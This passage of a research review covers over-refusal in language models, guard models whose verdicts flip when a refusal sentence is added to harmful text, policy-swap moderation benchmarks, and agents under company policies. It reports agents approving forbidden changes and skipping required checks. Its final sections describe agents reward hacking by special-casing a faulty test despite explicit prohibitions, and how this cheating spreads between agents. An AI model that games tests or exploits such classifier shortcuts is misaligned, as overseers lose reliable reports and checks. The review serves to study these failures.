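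The largest drop overstates the stock sentence's effect. On questions about money, the rate fell from 60% to 36% in the version trained with the stock sentence on "money", but it also fell to 42% in the other four versions. When each version is compared with the other four, which is fairer, adding the stock sentence for a word lowered the rate for that word by 6 to 17 percentage points, or about three to eight questions out of 50. The differences are small, but all five are in the expected direction. Because the versions had the same training requests and reasons, this is good evidence that stock refusals can attach to individual words.

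The experiment used small models and few safety examples, so we can't infer from it how much of the over-refusal in commercial models has this cause. It does show that models can learn noticeably different things from two sets of training data that contain the same judgements about what is harmful.

### Guard models that treat a refusal as proof of safety

A guard model checks requests and responses for harmful content, often as a filter around another model. It has to judge what a response contains, but it could also look for signs of a refusal. The two methods usually agree, because most refusals contain nothing harmful. They disagree when a response opens with a refusal and then gives harmful information.

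Refusals labeled "harmful" are almost absent from the data that Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. In the WildGuardMix dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". This is probably because developers often collect safe responses from models trained to refuse and harmful ones from models without that training.

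To test whether guard models had learned this shortcut, the researchers added one of three refusal sentences to harmful responses. They measured the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of these sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. For comparison, they also added unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentence added | Other sentence added |
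|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Aegis2, with reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Without the refusal sentences, WildGuard identified only 67.4% of the harmful responses, so adding the sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. On a second test set, the rate reached 59.4% when the sentence came at the end. The effect also grew as the added text became a more complete refusal. The fragment "fulfill your request" changed no verdicts, "I cannot" changed 4.6%, and the full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%. The guard was therefore responding to the refusal wording, and not just to any added text.

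The guards trained on Aegis2 reacted barely more to refusals than to unrelated sentences. That dataset includes 5,200 added safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or offering other help. A guard trained on them can't rely on refusal phrases to identify every safe response. The result fits the explanation that imbalanced data causes the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways. To settle the question, researchers would need to train the same guard on balanced and imbalanced versions of one dataset.

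Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut from seven guards without retraining them. They switched off the attention heads and neurons that contributed to the wrong verdicts, which were between 0.7% and 8.6% of these components. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal, and their average F1 score on this task fell only from 87.1 to 86.6.

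The repair largely removed the shortcut and left the recognition of real refusals almost intact. It also worked on other datasets and when the refusal came later in the response. However, these rates are for the same three sentences the researchers used to find the components, so they don't show how well the repair works for other refusals. One guard, GuardReasoner 1B, still changed its verdict on 11.7% of harmful responses.

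### Told to refuse only for harm

In the experiments described so far, the models learned when to refuse from training. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, instead stated the rule in the prompt. They gave three models that read images 900 harmless questions, each with an image that lacked the information needed to answer it. One instruction was to refuse unsafe or illegal requests and answer safe ones normally. Another was to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. These are the shares of questions each model refused when the instruction came before the question.

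| Model | No instruction | Refuse only for harm | Refuse without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 27.1% | 40.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 32.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% |

In this rule swap, the evidence instruction had a much larger effect than the harm instruction in all three models, so their refusals did not depend only on the word "refuse". But every question was harmless, so the harm instruction should not have added any refusals, and it almost doubled them in the smallest model.

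Few of the refusals cited safety. Across all three models and both positions of the harm instruction, such refusals made up between 0% and 2.4% of replies. In InternVL3-2B, most of the added refusals cited missing evidence, and many of the others gave no clear reason. The harm instruction seems to have made this model more likely to refuse in general. But the instruction also asked for a brief explanation, which may have led the model to detect that the picture didn't contain the answer. A control that asked for an explanation without mentioning refusal would separate these two possibilities.

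The small change in Qwen's total doesn't show that Qwen applied the rule, because a model that ignored the instruction would produce the same result. To tell the two apart, the test would also need some harmful questions. Changes in individual answers also partly cancel out in the total. With the harm instruction first, Qwen refused 6.3% of the questions that it had previously answered or attempted, while 7.9% changed in the other direction.

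Further training produced far more refusals, but some were unclear. After training on examples, InternVL3-2B refused 87.7% of the questions without any instruction. When it was tested with the evidence instruction as well, up to 30.8% of its responses included both refusal language and an attempt to answer. As with the stock sentences in Kim and Kim's experiment, a model can learn the wording of a refusal without reliably refusing.

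### Harm and refusal inside the model

Research on activations helps explain how a model can understand a harmless request and still refuse it. Earlier work found a direction in the activations that controls refusal, and many researchers took it to represent harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate direction represents harm.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations grouped these cases by whether they were harmful, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model was going to refuse.

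Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the model reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replied "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harm direction tended to change this reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it unchanged.

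The first result is strong evidence that the harm direction affects a judgement about harm, because a direction that only produced refusals would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The second result is weaker evidence because "No" often appears in refusals, so the refusal direction may have made that reply more likely whatever the model judged. A reader raised a similar point about an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce refusal words. As with the syllogisms, replacing "Certainly" and "No" with arbitrary labels would give a cleaner test.

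Zhao and colleagues also found that training models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their internal representation of harm. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats harm and refusal as separable directions and describes a training method that ties them more closely.

Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with harm, such as not knowing the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request is unanswerable because it concerns something invented or unknown, and another is unsafe or invades someone's privacy. The other two are close variants that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations on the answerable requests from its average activations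 on the refused ones.

The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best. The paper describes the shared part as dominant, but the directions are still 37 to 46 degrees apart. A probe trained to recognize refusals for harm also recognized refusals for ignorance 80 to 86% of the time. A probe trained on refusals for ignorance did much worse on refusals for harm, at 58 to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

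The directions differed most clearly in the last layers, where the difference between them was linked to words about uncertainty on one side and words about law and privacy on the other. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. In a published example, steering along the part of each direction specific to its kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave. The stated reason is therefore uncertain evidence of what caused a refusal.

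The order they propose is less certain, because they measured activations only at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. The model may already have represented the reason at the end of the user's request. They also kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so one would expect to find a shared refusal signal in those sets. The two studies are compatible if separate judgements about harm and ignorance feed into a common mechanism for refusing.

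### When a model registers harm but refuses for another reason

A model follows a rule against helping with harm only to the extent that its refusals depend on its representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues' steering results show that this representation can cause a refusal, and the stock sentences and the airport question show that wording can too. A model can therefore represent harm well and still follow the rule only partly.

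A model that refuses a harmless request may still represent it internally as harmless, in which case more examples of what counts as harm may not help. Training that ties refusal to this representation would be a better remedy, as the improvement from reasons that name the requested action suggests. A model that helps with a harmful request may likewise still represent it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector that reads the model's representation of harm directly, and it performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model.

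The representation of harm may also have gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction can differ between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A model that reliably represents harm in requests about weapons may not do so in requests about a new kind of fraud, and a detector built on familiar risks could miss that harm too.

A low over-refusal rate is most informative about untested requests when they cover similar subjects and the system prompt and filters are the same. A shop that sells kitchen knives, for example, should test messages such as "this handle is so loose it could kill someone." If the model refuses to process the return, the owner can send the same complaint in calmer words and separately ask the model whether the original message requests anything harmful. If the model answers "no" and accepts the calmer complaint, it probably understood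 the customer and refused because of the wording.

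## Content moderation when the policy is swapped

Refusal tests all use roughly the same boundary between harmful and harmless requests, while online platforms set their own boundaries and sometimes change them. A medical teaching site needs pictures of naked bodies that a children's site must block, so a guard model that screens images for both has to give different answers for the same picture. A test can therefore swap the policy while keeping the picture the same.

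### The same picture under two policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called PolicyShiftBench, which has 28 policies in seven risk categories, including nudity, violence, privacy and cultural sensitivity. One nudity policy, for a family platform, blocks exposed genitals, female nipples and swimwear in any context. Another, for medical reference, allows nudity in medical or educational images.

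The family policy prohibits a textbook's anatomical drawing of a naked woman, but the medical policy allows it. A model that blocks all nudity is right under only one of these policies, and so is a model that allows all textbook drawings. To be right under both, a model has to base its answer on the policy.

A model can't judge some of the food pictures correctly just by becoming stricter whenever a policy sounds strict. A policy for halal and kosher communities blocks pork and alcohol but allows beef, while one for Hindu communities blocks beef but allows pork and alcohol. The model has to block bacon and allow steak under the first policy and do the reverse under the second.

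The benchmark has 2,000 items made from 265 images. Each prompt contains seven policies, one per category, and the model should block the image if any of them requires it. For 262 of the images, the correct answer is to block in some items and allow in others. To label the items, three AI models answered simple factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed exposed genitals or came from a medical source. All three agreed on 97.5% of these attributes, and a majority vote settled the rest. A program then applied each policy's rule to the attributes, so no label depends on anyone's opinion of whether an image is acceptable. Human reviewers judged 95% of the labels they checked to be reasonable.

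The program's rules don't always match the wording of the policies, though. The general social media policy allows medical content, but the program's rule for that policy blocks exposed genitals unless the context is art, culture or sport. A model that allowed the anatomical drawing under this policy would be marked wrong despite having a good argument.

### Scoring pairs instead of single answers

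The policy shift score (PSS) measures how often a model answers correctly under both policies in a swap. Song and colleagues group the items that share an image and a risk category, then list every pair in each group whose correct answers differ. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers both items correctly.

s(x, c) = correct pairs / all pairs whose correct answers differ

PSS = average of s(x, c) over all groups that contain such a pair

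Suppose a picture appears under one policy that blocks it and three that allow it, which makes three pairs. A model that always blocks the picture scores 0 out of 3. A model that blocks it under the first policy and allows it under two of the other three scores 2 out of 3.

Here are the results in percent, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark. The first two rows are calculated for comparison.

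| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Flips a coin | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B's F1 of 59.2 is lower than the 66.7 a model would get by blocking everything. F1 rewards a model for catching violations, and half of the items are violations, so blocking freely can raise the score. Accuracy is less misleading, but a model that ignores the policy still gets 50%.

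Random guessing would get both sides of a pair right a quarter of the time. GuardReasoner-VL-3B and Llama Guard 4 score far below that, so they must usually give the same answer to a picture whatever the policy. Their other figures imply that GuardReasoner-VL-3B mostly blocked pictures and Llama Guard 4 mostly allowed them. Stronger models have come out since this test and may well do better than Gemini 3 Flash.

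People got 88% of the items right in one half and 90% in the other. If their mistakes on the two items in a pair were independent, they would get both items right in about 79% of pairs, so the best of these models probably scored well below them.

Some of the failures may come from poor vision. A model that doesn't detect the bacon will allow the picture under both food policies and appear to ignore them. But vision probably isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned first, which took about 13 seconds per image instead of 0.12. Reasoning may also have helped it inspect the picture, so a better check would be to give the model a written description of the picture and ask about the same policies.

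### Training on pairs that differ only in the policy

Song and colleagues then trained two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to follow the policy they were given. The first stage used 3,000 examples with the policies' order and names shuffled, so the models couldn't use either as a cue. The second stage used 1,908 matched pairs. The two examples in each pair have the same image and risk category, but one has a policy that blocks the image (q⁺) and the other has a policy that allows it (q⁻).

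Besides the usual training for correct answers, this stage uses a pair loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

Here s is the model's score for the answer that the image breaks the policy, and m is a chosen margin. The loss is zero when the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the other policy by at least m. For example, if m is 1 and the scores are 3.0 and 2.8, the loss is 0.8. Raising both scores equally would leave the loss at 0.8, so the model can reduce it only by responding to the difference between the policies.

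The 7B model's average F1 was 72.9 after the first stage and 76.9 after the second. It fell to 59.2 when the researchers used the matched pairs without the pair loss, so the extra examples alone don't explain the gain.

Half of the benchmark uses 16 policies from the first training stage, and the other half uses 12 that the models never saw in training. Comparing the halves can help show whether the models learned to read policies or just became familiar with more of them. These are the shift scores for each half.

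| Model | Policies seen in training | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 7B, after first stage | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| 7B, after paired training | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| 3B, after first stage | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| 3B, after paired training | 79.0 | 50.5 |

Paired training made the 7B model worse on the familiar policies and 13 points better on the new ones, as one would expect if it had begun to rely less on memory and more on the policy text. The 3B model did not improve on the new policies.

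The 7B model's accuracy still fell from 86.3% on familiar policies to 69.9% on held-out ones, and one unusual policy accounts for much of the drop. This policy, meant for a bank's identity checks, blocks every image except those of identity documents and bank cards. The other privacy policies all block such images. The trained 7B model was right on only 15.3% of the 150 items with this unusual policy, compared with 17.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 51.3% for GPT-5.4 and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without these items, the 7B model's accuracy on held-out policies would be about 80%.

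Models that hardly ever block anything scored close to zero on these items, so the correct answer must nearly always be to block. A typical item would be a landscape photo, which contains nothing private but is useless for an identity check. The trained model seems to have applied the usual privacy criteria and allowed the photo because it showed none of the usual risks.

The shift score apparently misses this failure because the held-out half has only one privacy policy, so no picture in it can have different answers under two privacy policies. The 7B model's score of 70.4 therefore seems to leave out its worst category. Anyone choosing a guard model should also look at its accuracy on each policy.

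The model seems to have a real but limited ability to read rules. It can apply a new list of things to block, but it often fails when the policy reverses the usual logic. The ability also extends to policies the researchers didn't write. Paired training and the stage before it raised the 7B model's score from 48.7 to 61.7 on the test from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an earlier study that also tests models on policies they haven't trained on.

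### Policies for text

Text policies are easier to produce in large numbers. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) combines about 5,000 rules into 40,000 policies and trains guard models to check conversations against them. One rule allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days, and others forbid discounts or any discussion of religion. The 543 test conversations use rules that don't appear in the training data.

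The 8B version of DynaGuard scored an F1 of 73.1 on this test. The Qwen3 model it was built from scored 60.7, and Llama Guard 3, which learned a fixed list of harms but accepts custom categories, scored 13.1. The variety of the training policies made a large difference. A smaller Qwen3 model scored 33.3 after training on ordinary safety data and 75.4 after the same amount of training on the new policies.

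But a model can do well on new rules without relying on them much, because conversations that break a company's rules may share recognizable features, such as an agent giving in to a pushy customer. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this with conversations that violated a policy, deleting only the violated rules so that the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first, while DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

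Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because another rule in the policy might forbid the same behaviour. It is also unclear whether the percentages cover only violations that the model had originally detected. If they cover all violations, Qwen3-4B may get credit for conversations it would have called safe anyway. Even so, a rate of 36% is a good reason to doubt that DynaGuard's verdicts depend on the particular rules as much as its F1 suggests.

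Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, used a text version of paired training. They wrote policies on seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, in five versions from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made small changes, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. The same post therefore had opposite labels under different policies. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a similar method that pairs the same content with a category it violates and with a closely related one it doesn't.

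A vague policy would have let the model rely on what it already treated as offensive, so Chakrabarti and colleagues revised each policy until an automated labelling system gave nearly the same labels under two wordings of it. Their 9-billion-parameter model then had an F1 of 91% on hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o, and 73% on harassment, the category where it scored lowest. The test used new posts and new versions of the policies, but these versions came from the same original policies as the training data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a policy with an unfamiliar structure.

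### A written policy or past decisions

A platform can also convey its policy by showing a model earlier decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared this method with giving the model a written policy, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they labelled themselves. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the best selection of examples. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. Using examples cost about three times as much with the commercial models and took more than six times as long with the open ones.

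The equal scores don't show that the models followed either the policy or the examples. Bluesky's categories include pornography, threats and graphic violence, which most platforms restrict, so most of the posts are probably agreement cases. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the policy did roughly halve the share of posts that models flagged, and it improved F1 by up to 25%. But a long list of exceptions might make a model more lenient in general. To check this, a tester could delete one exception and see whether verdicts change only for the posts that exception covers.

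Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to cite the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a cited rule may not be what produced the decision. A version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. Specialized safety training seems to have made the model less able to use a policy it hadn't learned.

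### Policies about invented concepts

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on policies that no platform has ever had. It includes three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The simplest has about 16 separate rules, and the second adds exceptions and conditions. The hardest has a similar structure but expresses everything in invented concepts, which the prompt defines.

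A model has to list every rule the chatbot broke, usually about six. With six broken rules, an exact list gets full credit, and a list with at most one omission and one false addition gets half. The table gives average credit in percent. It includes gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which OpenAI designed to apply whatever policy the prompt contains.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
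|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 17.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With the whole policy in the prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell from 56.8% to 2.1%, but most of the drop came from the exceptions and conditions, before any invented concepts appeared. The effect of invented concepts is clearer when the model judges one rule at a time, with the relevant context already picked out. In that setting, exceptions made almost no difference, but invented concepts cut the score by more than half.

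Unfamiliarity may not explain all of that. The invented policies were also longer, contained more conditional rules and came from a different model. GPT-5.5 gained 14.5 points on them when it used its highest reasoning effort instead of its lowest, but its score on the separate rules hardly rose. So part of the difficulty probably comes from applying so many new definitions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people, who might also find these policies hard.

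DynaGuard's low scores are further evidence that training a model on thousands of policies doesn't necessarily teach it to apply new ones. Here it had to judge one rule at a time, which should have been easier than its usual task, although the different prompt format may have lowered its scores.

Invented concepts keep a model from relying on familiar ones, as nonsense words do in a syllogism, but they don't make a wrong answer more plausible. Policies that allow what guard models usually block are a better test of whether a model follows the rule when a wrong answer is more plausible. Hoover and colleagues included some, such as a medical policy that permits anatomical terms, but their overall F1 score also reflects other difficulties, such as counting and long conversations.

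Suppose the shop asks for photos of damaged goods and has a guard model block any photo that doesn't show damage. This policy is reversed in the same way as the bank's. The owner should test the model with a harmless holiday photo as well as an offensive one, because a model that looks for the usual risks will block the offensive photo but let the holiday photo through.

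## Agents that work under written rules

A guard model judges a single message or picture. An agent is a model that can also act by calling tools, such as a program that cancels an order. The shop's refund model is an agent if it can pay the refund itself. An agent has to keep to its rules throughout a conversation, even if the customer insists, leaves things out or changes their mind.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of agents working under a written company policy, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer from a script, and the agent has tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the only final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. It also checks that the agent gave any information the customer needed. This scoring misses some violations,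 such as processing a correct return without first getting the customer's explicit agreement, which the policy requires.

The agent attempts each task several times, because a company needs it to get the same request right every time. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

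### Deleting the policy

Yao and colleagues also deleted the policy from the prompt and ran the tasks again. These are the success rates on a single attempt.

| Domain and model | With the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| Retail, GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| Airline, GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 9.6% |

In retail, GPT-4o did nearly as well without the policy. Yao and colleagues explain that the retail rules are close to common sense. For example, a customer can exchange a shirt for another size but not for a shoe. In most of the tasks that GPT-4o solved, the policy and the plausible action therefore probably agreed, so its success is little evidence that it used the policy.

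The airline's rules are more arbitrary. For example, a silver member flying economy gets two free bags, and a passenger in basic economy can change cabin but not flight. Without the policy document, GPT-4o lost two thirds of its successes on the airline tasks, so it must have been using the document for many of them. GPT-3.5 lost almost nothing, but it was already failing nine tasks in ten with the document.

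The two domains are hard to compare because deleting the retail policy did not remove all the retail rules. The description of the exchange tool repeats that the agent can use it only once per order and must get the customer's confirmation, and the tool's code rejects an exchange for a different product. The airline policy, however, warns that the tools don't check its rules on changing flights or cancelling. It also contains facts, such as the current date, which an agent needs to tell whether a booking is less than 24 hours old, so some of the airline loss may come from missing information. Changing a rule instead of deleting the policy, for example by raising the baggage allowance from two bags to three, would avoid both problems.

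GPT-4o's mistakes in retail were mostly wrong details, such as choosing the wrong lamp from a long list. About a quarter were wrong decisions under the policy. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The agent exchanged one item first, which used up the only exchange the policy allowed. People normally deal with requests one at a time in conversation, so the agent may have been following that custom, but it would have made the same mistake if it had lost track of the rule.

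### Forbidden requests

Later studies use τ²-bench, a 2025 successor that adds a telecom company. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a second model between the agent and the database. Whenever the agent tries to change something, this checker reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist. It then either allows the change, or blocks it and explains what is missing.

The agent has to refuse a forbidden request in 24 of the airline tasks and make a permitted change in the other 26. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved in all four attempts.

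| Agent | Must refuse, alone | Must refuse, with checker | Must act, alone | Must act, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

The checker was always the same model as the agent. These models can evidently apply the rules well enough to refuse when their only job is to check a proposed change, so lacking the rules probably doesn't explain the agents' wrong approvals. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes with the same policy and checklist, it solved 83.3% of the refusal tasks, so most of the benefit depended on a separate checker.

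Most customer service conversations in which someone asks for a change probably end with the change, so a model that wrongly approves one errs towards what usually happens. The pattern of GPT-5.4's errors partly supports this explanation. It made 13 errors in 96 attempts at the refusal tasks, all in the same six tasks. Random slips would probably have been spread over about eleven tasks. Something about those six requests made the wrong answer more likely, though the reason may only be that their rules were harder to apply.

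A more persuasive customer made little difference. When Kang and colleagues had the simulated customer insist that a supervisor had already approved the request, GPT-5.4, working without a checker, still solved 75.0% of the refusal tasks. It solved 70.8%, one task fewer, when the customer falsely claimed to have completed the required steps earlier. An agent that tended to give in to a plausible story should have done worse.

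All three agents did much worse on the tasks where they had to act. A tendency to grant requests can't explain that. Many of these failures are probably slips, since the agent has to get every detail of the change right.

### Skipped steps

An agent can also make the right change without checking that the policy allows it, for example by cancelling a booking without first looking it up. On the airline tasks that required action, 33.8% of GPT-5.4's changes lacked a required lookup. The checker reduced this only to 29.1%, though it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 14.7% to 4.2%. If the booking qualifies, the final database doesn't show that the lookup was skipped. The agent has in effect assumed that the booking is typical, and it will be wrong when one isn't.

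Kang, Yu and Hwang's next system, *POLICYGUIDE* (2026), deals with procedures. It represents each policy as a flow chart. A separate model tracks where the conversation is on the chart and gives the agent its next step. With this system, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62% on average across the three domains. It rose from 19% to 61% in telecom but only from 60% to 61% in retail.

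Many of the telecom rules require steps in a fixed order. To collect an overdue payment, for example, the agent must check that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment and confirm that the bill is paid. Two of the researchers wrote a list of such requirements, including identifying the customer, diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it and getting consent. They checked 160 runs in each setup against this list.

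| Setup | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and every required step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 |
| Agent with PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| Agent with the flow chart in its prompt | 78 | 63 |
| Agent with PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

The unguided agent broke the required procedure in almost two thirds of its successes. PolicyGuard didn't help with this, because it intervenes only when the agent tries to change the database, and much of the telecom work is giving instructions to the customer.

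Occasional missed steps could produce these figures. In its successful runs, the unguided agent followed 86.4% of the required steps on average. If a run had seven required steps and the agent had an independent 86.4% chance of following each one, it would follow all seven about 36% of the time, close to the observed 35%.

Adding the flow chart to the prompt more than doubled the number of runs that followed every step, but left the number of correct outcomes almost unchanged. The chart came from the same policy, so the agent could follow most of these rules once they were laid out in order. This fits an agent that loses track of rules in a long document better than one that prefers some customary procedure. Still, only the agent with the external guide could reliably complete the telecom tasks that required a change. It solved 68% of them in all four attempts, compared with 5% for the agent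 alone or with only the chart.

Checkers can also apply a rule too literally. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation, with "yes" in brackets. In one PolicyGuard run, the Gemini checker blocked a change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply was not the single word "yes". The agent had solved that task in all four attempts without the checker, but succeeded only once with it.

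### Policies with gaps

In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when the wording of a policy differs from what the company presumably wants. For example, the τ-bench retail policy allows a customer to exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, so a customer whose chair arrives broken can't exchange it for an identical one. The researchers found four such gaps and wrote 30 new tasks around them. An agent passes a task if it does what the company presumably meant.

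| Model | Airline, original tasks | Airline, gap tasks | Retail, original tasks | Retail, gap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 1% | 82% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 30% | 87% | 47% |

Choi and colleagues count a literal refusal as a failure, but it can be good evidence of rule-following. If the policy forbids an exchange that most shops would make, an agent that refuses it is following the written rule rather than custom. When they gave Gemini written clarifications of the airline rules, its success rate on the gap tasks rose from 1% to 90%. This test is close to a rule swap, and it shows that Gemini's decisions depended heavily on the stated rule. However, the clarifications generally made the rules more generous, so the test doesn't show how well Gemini would follow a change that made a rule less customary.

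The scores don't show how often agents follow the letter of a policy in general. The researchers looked for gaps among tasks that four leading models consistently failed, so they would have missed gaps where the models did what the company wanted.

Some of the airline tasks are also poor conflict cases. In one group, travel insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons under the policy, but the agent must accept a work conflict or a lost job as a reason to match the answer key. Real insurers often refuse such claims, so usual practice may match the written rule. In another group, the agent must offer compensation for a delay to match the answer key. The customer in the published examples complains but doesn't ask for compensation, and a separate rule in the policy forbids agents to offer it unless asked.

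The broken chair is a clearer conflict, because most shops would replace it. Both models departed from the written rule more often in the retail tasks than in the airline tasks, which is consistent with custom having some influence. But the difference may have another cause, since there were only nine retail gap tasks and all of them were about replacing faulty goods.

An agent that replaces the chair might be following custom, or it might have concluded that whoever wrote the rule didn't think of damaged goods. To tell which, the tester could add a sentence confirming that the rule covers damaged goods too. An agent that was trying to follow the rule's purpose should then refuse to replace the chair.

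### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and can see what other agents have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models to test whether this affects agents' compliance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so any correct program would fail it. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

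The instructions clearly prohibited agents from modifying, deleting or bypassing tests, writing special cases for test inputs, or altering the system that ran the tests. Agents that couldn't complete the task were allowed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic system marked submissions in the file as accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

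Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which no work had a label. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The effect seems to depend mostly on what is in the agent's current conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first problem had also come with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

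### Whether the agents thought the rule no longer applied

The agents could have inferred from the accepted cheats that the rule had lapsed, as a new employee reasonably might after seeing managers routinely approve something the handbook forbids. Some results support this. When told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty file and no such message. Changing only the label on a cheat also changed how many agents copied it.

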